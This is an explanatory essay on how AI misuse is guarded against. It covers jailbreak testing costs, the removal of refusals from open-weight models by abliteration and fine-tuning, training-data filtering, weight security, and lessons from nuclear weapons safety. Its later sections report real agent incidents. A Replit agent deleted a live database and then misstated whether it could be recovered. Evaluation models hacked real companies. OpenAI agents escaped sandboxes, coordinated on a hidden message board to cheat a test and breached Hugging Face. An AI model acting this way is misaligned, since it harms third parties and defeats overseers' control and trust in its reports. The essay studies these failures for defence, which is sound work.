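FAR.AI avoided some of these problems by testing four leading models under identical conditions and estimating what a reliable jailbreak would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that its testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 cost under $300 each, and only $24 in Grok's weakest subject.

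The search cost $14,000 and failed, so a successful attack could cost a little more or far more. The $14,000 is slightly less than the top bounty in Anthropic's first programme. A ransomware gang can afford that much, though a teenager with a grudge probably can't.

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how hard it is to fool. In data from a public attack competition, differences in the models' scientific ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort a company puts into its defences and which models it chooses to protect. A company with weak defences could therefore do much better by using methods its rivals already use.

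Protection also varies by subject within a single model. The institute found biological misuse among the best defended areas, and often found jailbreaks for other harmful requests much more easily. Models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Companies have put their strongest classifiers on biology, which is also easier to protect than computer security because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the dangerous questions. The results in the table above all come from questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they are weak evidence of how well the same company's model would resist a hacker.

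### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026, partly because cyber abilities are difficult to protect. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June with what it called its strongest safeguards ever. Its classifiers deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless so that dangerous ones were less likely to get through. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

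Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Willison (2026), a programmer who was sending the model a message every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening, Eastern time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

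A safeguard failure prompted the suspension, but its legal basis was an export order, and it affected all users because an identity check was missing. The failure itself may not have been serious. Anthropic tried the Amazon task on weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on writing the exploit code succeeded, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier to check.

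Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one technique, which the company already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the model would resist a new one. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company says testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

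Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on how to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on how much capability it gives the attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much skill it needs, and how easily other people could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low for capability if Anthropic's tests are right, while a universal jailbreak posted on a public forum would score high on almost every criterion. In November the Frontier Model Forum released a first common framework for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. A shared scale might have helped the government decide whether the Amazon report warranted an order or a repair.

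### Misuse outside tests

Real attackers don't submit reports, so most of what we know about them comes from the accounts that developers catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that an AI model had written. In both cases, the criminals got useful work out of the model before the company stopped them.

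Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It analysed the accounts and found that the most dangerous users now stood out for their orchestration, roughly how they organised the work, rather than for their technical skill. A safeguard that examines requests one at a time may miss orchestration.

The evidence is less clear for biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could have aided weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic could not establish whether the research was legitimate, so the five cases could include several would-be attackers or none. It banned accounts, choosing caution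 because missing a real plot could do so much harm, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

David Stiefel directs biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. In the organisation's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he calls it most encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts in the report and used them to improve its safeguards. He is right that this is more useful than arguing about hypotheticals. But a company can report only the misuse it notices. If Anthropic caught five suspicious projects, it would publish the same five cases whether it had missed none or fifty. Reports like this one show that people try to misuse models and that monitoring catches some of them, but not what share it catches.

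Successful attacks are also hard to interpret. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Such attacks don't by themselves show that safeguards failed, because the attackers may have used models that had none.

### What a failed attack proves

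In the best published result, testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's final version in 1,736 hours, which is less than a year of full-time work for one person.

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady average rate of one every H hours. The chance of finding none in N hours is then

chance of finding none = e^(−N/H)

If H were 580 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would be about 5%. So the test is fairly good evidence that people like these testers would need more than 580 hours on average. For one attacker, 580 hours is more than three months of full-time effort, and many would give up, but a team of fifty could put in the same hours in a day and a half of work.

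Anthropic would need about 100,000 hours of testing without a successful attack to show, with the same confidence, that a team of fifty would take at least four months on average to succeed. No result described here comes close to that, so the evidence that safeguards hold is much stronger for attacks by lone amateurs than for attacks by states.

Assuming a steady rate is also generous, because attackers learn as they work. The only universal jailbreak for one of the intermediate versions took its finder 100 hours. If breaking a system takes one person 100 hours of sustained work, 190 people who each try for nine hours will find nothing, even though they spend about 1,700 hours in total. A test with fewer people working for longer would better show what a serious attacker could do.

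A safeguard can pass a large test and still fail against better attackers. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on its two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert testers outside the programme then found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Other features of these tests make safeguards look weaker than they are. In the first bounty programme, Anthropic told testers which of their answers had passed and let them try again. Real attackers don't get that help, and they also risk losing their accounts, which the tests mostly didn't simulate. The tests measured the classifiers, which are only part of what an attacker has to get past.

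Test results also go out of date, because attackers publish jailbreaks and developers repair them. AI assistance could speed this up. In December 2026 the UK institute reported on its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy that had taken five months to build. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts a typical run at about 15 hours and $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute said the newer models had carried out original security research on their own, which it had not seen before. It ran the test without the safeguards used in the public versions, so the result shows what those safeguards have to restrain but doesn't measure how well they do it.

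It also suggests that the price of searching for jailbreaks could fall. At $168 for 15 hours, 1,736 hours of the model's time would cost about $19,000. Nobody has shown that such a model can find jailbreaks as well as Anthropic's testers, and breaking into a network is a different skill. But if it could, an attacker could spend about that much to repeat a test that took many people, and could run a hundred searches at once. Developers can run the same searches before release and fix what they find, which would keep them ahead as long as they search harder than attackers do. The attacker would also need a capable model that doesn't refuse to help, and the surest way to get one is to run it on his own computers.

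## What if the model's weights are public or stolen?

Someone who has a model's weights can run it without most of the safeguards described so far. They can leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs, and undo the training that makes the model refuse. The developer can't see their requests, close their account or ask who they are. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data holds up best, because an attacker then has to put the knowledge back, which takes effort and the right documents.

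An attacker may have downloaded the weights legally, since companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish some of theirs, or stolen them from a company that keeps them private. Either way, the developer can't get them back. A developer that learns of a jailbreak in a model on its own servers can patch the model for every user. If the weights are public, a patch reaches only the people who choose to install it, which attackers won't do.

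### How people remove refusals

Refusal training is easy to undo because it changes so little of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. A little more fine-tuning removes it. This can even happen by accident, when a company trains a model further on its own harmless documents.

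A popular method called abliteration takes even less work. It finds the pattern of activations that accompanies a refusal and alters the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested how models respond to requests that a terrorist might make. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety, and an abliterated copy scored about 3, according to Yeni Şafak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests*. In 2024 abliterated copies of new models took more than 24 days on average to appear online. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo* reports that the average is now under three days, and that a copy of one Alibaba model appeared in 24 hours.

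Few attackers need to do this themselves. Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. One neo-Nazi had used such a model to build an extremist chatbot and was selling access for $14.88. Otherwise, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorist groups were using the models it tested.

The safety scores measure how readily a model helps, but that help may still be useless. Llama 3.1 8B is small and dates from 2024, so its uncensored advice may be little better than a web search. *Guardrails Under Test*, which describes the pilot of the same tests, distinguishes a model's ability, which limits how much it could help, from its guardrails, which determine how much of that help it gives. It concludes that guardrails can probably be removed from every open-weight model, which makes releasing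 one "potentially catastrophically irreversible". If so, the danger will grow as open models improve, even if removing the guardrails gets no easier. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore count only the protection that survives tampering.

### Keeping the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering the training data would give that kind of protection. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small for a modern model. A keyword search flagged documents that contained several terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and let through the rest, which made up more than 90% of the total. The strictest filter discarded everything flagged. A milder one used a small classifier to review the flagged documents meant for the last stage of training, which roughly halved the number discarded from that stage. The filtering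 used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer without reading them. In the harder of two formats, where the model can't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

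The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps of such training, often far fewer, but the filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the best rival method, circuit breaking. That method trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous subjects.

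The attack's ten thousand steps took only 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $136 at a hypothetical $4 per chip-hour. Finding the documents is harder. The attack used 24,453 of them, from a collection whose creators said it cost over $200,000 to make, including the accompanying tests. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than these harmless substitutes. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur with a rented computer, but it is less likely to stop a state weapons programme, which already employs people who know the literature.

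Even without fine-tuning, the filtered models answered well when the researchers pasted a relevant passage into the conversation. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, and filtering and circuit breaking together did better than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage can also read it, so the model gives them less additional help. That is more reassuring for a small model than for one that could explain the passage and plan the next experiment.

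They also trained models on biology texts that another model had rewritten to be wrong, which is close to the "false learning" that the Frontier Model Forum lists. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the fake documents taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess well.

All of this evidence comes from tests of factual recall on small models that could not hold a conversation. A much more capable model might be better at working out what the filter removed. Filtering would probably be less effective against hacking, because much of the dangerous knowledge is ordinary programming.

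### Protecting the weights from thieves

A company that keeps its weights private still has to stop people from copying them. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and within a week somebody had leaked it online.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a scale in 2024 that rates how well a company protects its model weights. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker the company should be able to stop.

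| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND said that stopping the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It did not claim it could stop a state that specifically targeted the company, which puts it below RAND's top two security levels.

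One of Anthropic's measures limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. If a model takes up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying it takes more than 11 days.

A stolen model may reach fewer attackers than a published one, because a government that steals a model has good reason to keep quiet and may be the only attacker with a copy. But the developer may then never learn that it needs to warn anyone. Attacks may also become cheaper, since RAND wrote its scale when skilled hackers were scarce, and models such as GPT-6.2 Astra can now do some of their work.

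Filtering could also help against theft. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could serve a model that lacks dangerous knowledge and let trusted users connect it to a separate database containing that knowledge. A thief who got only the weights would then get a model without the dangerous knowledge.

### Where the first major attack might come from

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper, who also co-led the filtering experiments, defines a major event as terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more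 than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds.

Casper expects the model involved to be either open-weight or a closed model with poor safeguards. He argues that the developer of a closed model can combine refusals, filters and user monitoring, which together make the model very hard to misuse consistently, so an attacker will do better elsewhere. Fine-tuning an open model to remove its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most. FAR.AI's results fit this argument, since its testers found some closed models far easier to break than others.

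Some evidence points the other way. Antonia Juelich, another of the paper's authors, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, which reprints her article, they described using major frontier systems to make bombs deadlier, operate captured weapons and study failed attacks. The group had been using AI since 2023. She also cites a November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, whose investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

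These findings don't refute Casper's prediction, because they mostly concern bombs and guns. An attacker is most likely to need an open model for biology, where closed models are best protected. Someone planning a bombing may have no reason to switch from the chatbot he already uses. So the prediction is more convincing for a biological attack than for terrorism in general, and a bombing planned with a popular closed model could kill more than 50 people before an attack using an open model does.

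### How long a restriction lasts

Even if every closed model were perfectly protected, open models would eventually catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and Casper puts the gap at about six months. O'Brien and colleagues cited six to twelve months in 2025. These estimates use different measures, so they don't prove that the gap is shrinking.

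Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in June 2026. If open models are four to seven months behind, an open model with similar cyber abilities should appear between October 2026 and January 2027. Casper expected one by around Christmas. A restriction can still be worthwhile even if it lasts only half a year, because it keeps those abilities from most attackers in the meantime, but it postpones much of the risk instead of removing it.

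The lag is an average over many abilities, and a particular dangerous ability could take longer to reach open models, especially if their developers filter their data. The lag also depends on whether someone with a capable model decides to publish it. Anyone who steals the closed model faces no lag.

Falling costs make those decisions hard to rely on. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing than GPT-3. A government that wanted to restrict every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise more developers each year, including smaller ones, and perhaps eventually private citizens.

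### What to do with the time

Bernardi and colleagues therefore call for adaptation, their term for preparing society for dangerous abilities that are already widely available. They divide it into three types by when each takes effect. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

Screening DNA orders is a form of avoidance. A model can help design a genetic sequence, but an attacker who can't make the DNA has to buy it. Screening works the same way whether the model was open, stolen or jailbroken. However, the attacker can get around it by finding one supplier that doesn't screen.

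If trusted users get a capable model first, they can find and patch software vulnerabilities before attackers can use an equally capable open model to find them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for vetted defenders make most sense as a way to use this head start. But a patch protects only those who install it, and some hospitals and factories run equipment that nobody has updated in years.

Public health work limits the damage from an outbreak through early detection, stocks of masks and medicines, and fast vaccine development, but much of this takes longer than the lag of four to seven months. Scientists developed the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines at record speed, and authorisation still came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. The lag may be long enough to repair a lot of software, but it is too short to pass a screening law and build a vaccine factory. A government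 that starts preparing only when a company announces a dangerous model will probably finish after the open version appears.

### The case for publishing weights

Publishing weights also has large benefits, including some for safety. Outside researchers can study an open model's internal workings and try to break its safeguards in ways that a company's public service does not allow. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could do this.

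Open models also help defenders. A security team can run one on its own computers without sending a client's secrets to an AI company, and no company can refuse the team's requests. When Claude Fable 5 went offline, people with an open model on their own machines could keep working. Developers can't recall an open model, which is dangerous when an attacker has it but also protects honest users from losing access.

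Bernardi and colleagues add that open weights encourage innovation and spread power over a technology that a few companies might otherwise control. For example, a biologist who can't get approval from an American company can still download an open model. But Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that people have already used open models to do harm, including by making sexual images of children and of people who never consented.

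Most of these benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares how governments and developers treat open-weight models, finds no commonly adopted standard for when to release one. It proposes tiers of openness based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. To show convincingly that a model's weights are safe to publish, testers would have to tamper with them as users will. They would strip out the refusals, fine-tune the model on the material filtered out of its training data, give it the relevant papers, and then measure how much it helps with a weapon. If it still can't help much, publishing it adds little danger. Otherwise, the developer could keep it on its own servers until DNA screening and other defences improve.

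## How can dangerous mistakes be made harder?

Designers can make a dangerous mistake harder by requiring several separate things to happen before a system can do serious harm, and by making the system stop when one of its parts fails. Unlike with safeguards against malicious users, usually nobody is trying to get past these protections. But users, employees and AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software) encounter them all day, so even a very low error rate eventually produces an accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six, or about 1 in 23,500, where a model had attacked real organisations. Three organisations were breached in those six runs.

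A safeguard also becomes less effective when it gets in people's way every day, because even honest people look for ways around it. For example, people wedge open fire doors that they use often.

### Always and never

Designers of nuclear weapons have worked on this problem since the 1940s. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the American standard is that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. In *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, Brewer (2018) equates "always" with reliability and "never" with safety.

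A bomb in pieces can't explode by accident, and for some years the United States kept the nuclear material for its bombs in a separate vault. Few people could enter the vault, and mechanical locks enforced a two-person rule, according to Crawford (2023). Later weapons came sealed, with the nuclear material already inside, so designers had to build the protection into the weapon.

One such protection is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right codes. The Nuclear Weapon Archive explains that two codes must be entered at about the same time, so nobody can arm a weapon alone. A second person can catch a misread order as well as stop a traitor. But locks also put the "always" half of the standard at risk. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros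 for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it.

Codes don't prevent a detonation in a plane crash, where a fire or a broken wire might send electricity to the detonators. Modern American weapons therefore keep the firing circuits behind an electrical barrier. Electricity can get through only at switches called strong links, which respond to a signal that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The barrier also encloses weak links, parts that the weapon needs to fire and that stop working early in an accident, for example when they get hot. Engineers call this design fail-safe because any accident bad enough to defeat the strong links should break the weak links first, leaving the weapon unable to fire.

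The explosives around the nuclear material need protection too. They have to go off on all sides at once to cause a nuclear explosion. In a "one-point safe" weapon, a detonation that starts at a single point, such as where a bullet hits, tears the assembly apart instead.

In 1968 the US government required the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to be below 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below 1 in a million in a crash or fire. The US stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the 1960s. If each had just met the first limit, the chance that any of them would ever detonate accidentally in normal conditions would have been about 1 in 32,000.

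Engineers can't crash a million bombs to test the second limit, so they have to argue from the design. Two barriers that each fail in 1 accident out of 1,000 would meet the limit only if they fail independently, and a fire can damage both at once. Weak links help because the heat that threatens the barriers also disables the bomb.

### Close calls

The bombs in the early accidents were not built to these limits. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which completed most of its arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

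In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. The bomber was there as a safety measure, to watch an early-warning radar and report whether an attack had destroyed it. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a nuclear explosion could have cut commanders off from both the radar and the bomber, just as a Soviet attack would have.

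In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

Scholars disagree about whether good management can prevent such accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, because their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

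Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, were more hopeful. They studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work every day with few disasters. They credited constant training, backups, leaders who put safety first, and giving authority to the people closest to the danger. On a carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations.

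Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear forces. He had expected the record to favour the optimists, but he found many more near misses than he had anticipated, and organisations often explained them away instead of learning from them. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but that is weaker evidence for the optimists than it seems. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 1% a year, there would still be a 45% chance of 80 years without one.

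Sagan seems to have the stronger argument about nuclear weapons. A carrier crew lands aircraft thousands of times a year and learns from every bad landing, whereas nobody can practise a nuclear war. AI agents do millions of ordinary tasks, so a carrier crew's methods should work fairly well against the agents' everyday errors. Those methods offer less reassurance about a rare disaster that nobody can practise for.

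### Telling an agent what not to do

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent several days in July 2025 building an application with Replit's AI agent. He told it repeatedly to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It told him that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

The agent had disregarded an instruction and then given false information about the damage. The human error was designing the product so that an agent could experiment on live data. Nothing separated test records from real ones, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to add that separation. An instruction to an agent is a warning, the kind of protection that safety engineers rank last.

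A false statement in the models' instructions contributed to Anthropic's three incidents. The company had been using a test environment from a contractor, Irregular, to measure how well its models could hack. The models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. They were told that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
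|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on a public registry, from which 15 real systems ran it | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was a simulation |
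| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The human error was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about the connection. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could search. Barriers were missing too. Nobody had properly checked the connections before the tests or watched the logs during them, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses in released models to measure what the models could do without them. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until late July. The two victims it could initially reach hadn't noticed anything.

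The models mistook real systems for an exercise, the reverse of the 1979 error. Officers in 1979 could check a separate source, but Mythos 5 relied on its own reasoning. It took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as proof that somebody had staged everything.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training that gets a model to act as its developer intends. Although this conclusion is convenient for the company, the open connection and the false instruction support it for two of the models. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that the system was real. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic rightly cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

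### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 was more serious because its agents broke through a real barrier. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. They could get software only from a store that OpenAI ran internally. The store was partly a safety measure, since it meant the agents didn't have to contact public sites. But like the precaution at Thule, it created a new danger, because it had its own internet connection and the agents found flaws in the store that let them use it.

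In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the store. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

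Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, because they thought it might hold the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI traced the attack to them only on 20 July, after they had moved on to its internal systems and set off another alert. Most of the agents already had the text they needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they kept going to satisfy an extra check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

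Several human errors contributed. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had given the agents no good way to give up. One team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know how much the agents were communicating. A sailor who saw a comparable hazard on an aircraft carrier would have stopped the landings before investigating.

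The agents' behaviour came partly from their training, in which some had been rewarded for cheating. Some agents, however, wrote that the hacking was unethical and refused to join in. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as permission. A two-person rule would not have helped there, because the second agent had the same goal and no authority to approve anything.

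The most important missing barrier was monitoring. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running during these tests. The safeguards in its public products were also off. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. OpenAI ran this experiment itself, and its technical report describes similar results as preliminary.

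Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Nobody had ordered an attack, but the agents searched for gaps as persistently as attackers do, so a barrier strong enough for ordinary accidents was too weak for them. Developers who test capable agents need defences that would also withstand a skilled hacker.

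### Cutting connections and permissions

OpenAI reduced its models' connections after July but kept some for logging, measurement and checking identities. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured system for looking up web addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI then set its own agents to attack the remaining connections, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In October, OpenAI said it would train its most advanced models without live internet access, using a large collection of stored web pages instead. Anthropic had begun restricting its newer models' internet access two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει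 τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

The surest method would be to separate the data centres physically from the internet. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler objected that research teams would then have to work at the data centres, and he doubted that the benefit would justify this. OpenAI instead relies on several layers of isolation. Risky code runs in its own virtual machine, surrounded by two separate sets of network controls, so that a flaw in one should not let the code out. The reasoning is much like that behind a bomb's barriers, and it depends on the same assumption that the layers won't fail together.

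Another old principle, least privilege, is to give each program only the access its task requires. OpenAI had let many research jobs share one set of credentials for the software store, and it removed those credentials after the outage. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes how the company applies the principle to Codex, its programming agent, on a customer's computer. By default, the agent can change files in the project it is working on and read many others, but it can't use the network. It might read a password, but it can't directly send it anywhere. OpenAI admits that this leaves gaps. For example, the agent could alter a program in the project that the user later runs without restrictions.

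OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, combines these measures into four layers: alignment training, sandboxes, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. How much OpenAI relies on each layer changes as a model moves from research to use by staff and then by customers. Once employees start using a model, they can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's messages and code. OpenAI then depends more on alignment and monitoring, so training a model offline only postpones some of the danger.

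The November post is OpenAI's own description of its practice, but outsiders have started to check parts of that practice. That month OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They get access to some internal systems, though thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

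### Asking first, stopping and undoing

A system can also ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible, but this works only if it asks rarely. Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands in a morning will probably approve the next one without reading it. OpenAI's "auto-review" therefore has a second model examine commands that need special permission, and then block the risky ones or ask the user. OpenAI says that in preliminary tests on records from July, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The reviewing model is a better second approver than the agent that posted "GO", because its task is to find reasons to refuse, but it may still miss the same problems as the model it reviews.

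If an agent gets past these checks, someone has to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

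In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room itself breaks down, every research job loses access to the models, so it fails safe, like a weak link (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Each job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a structured argument that it is safe enough. But in September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called such cases an "aspirational north star", so approval may mean less than it would in aviation.

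The 35 seconds are a small part of the delay. In September the monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If that person had used the full 30 minutes, the model could have had internet access for about 45 minutes.

OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new monitoring, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the point when the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitoring using what it learned from that incident, so this is weaker evidence than the September alert, which flagged something new.

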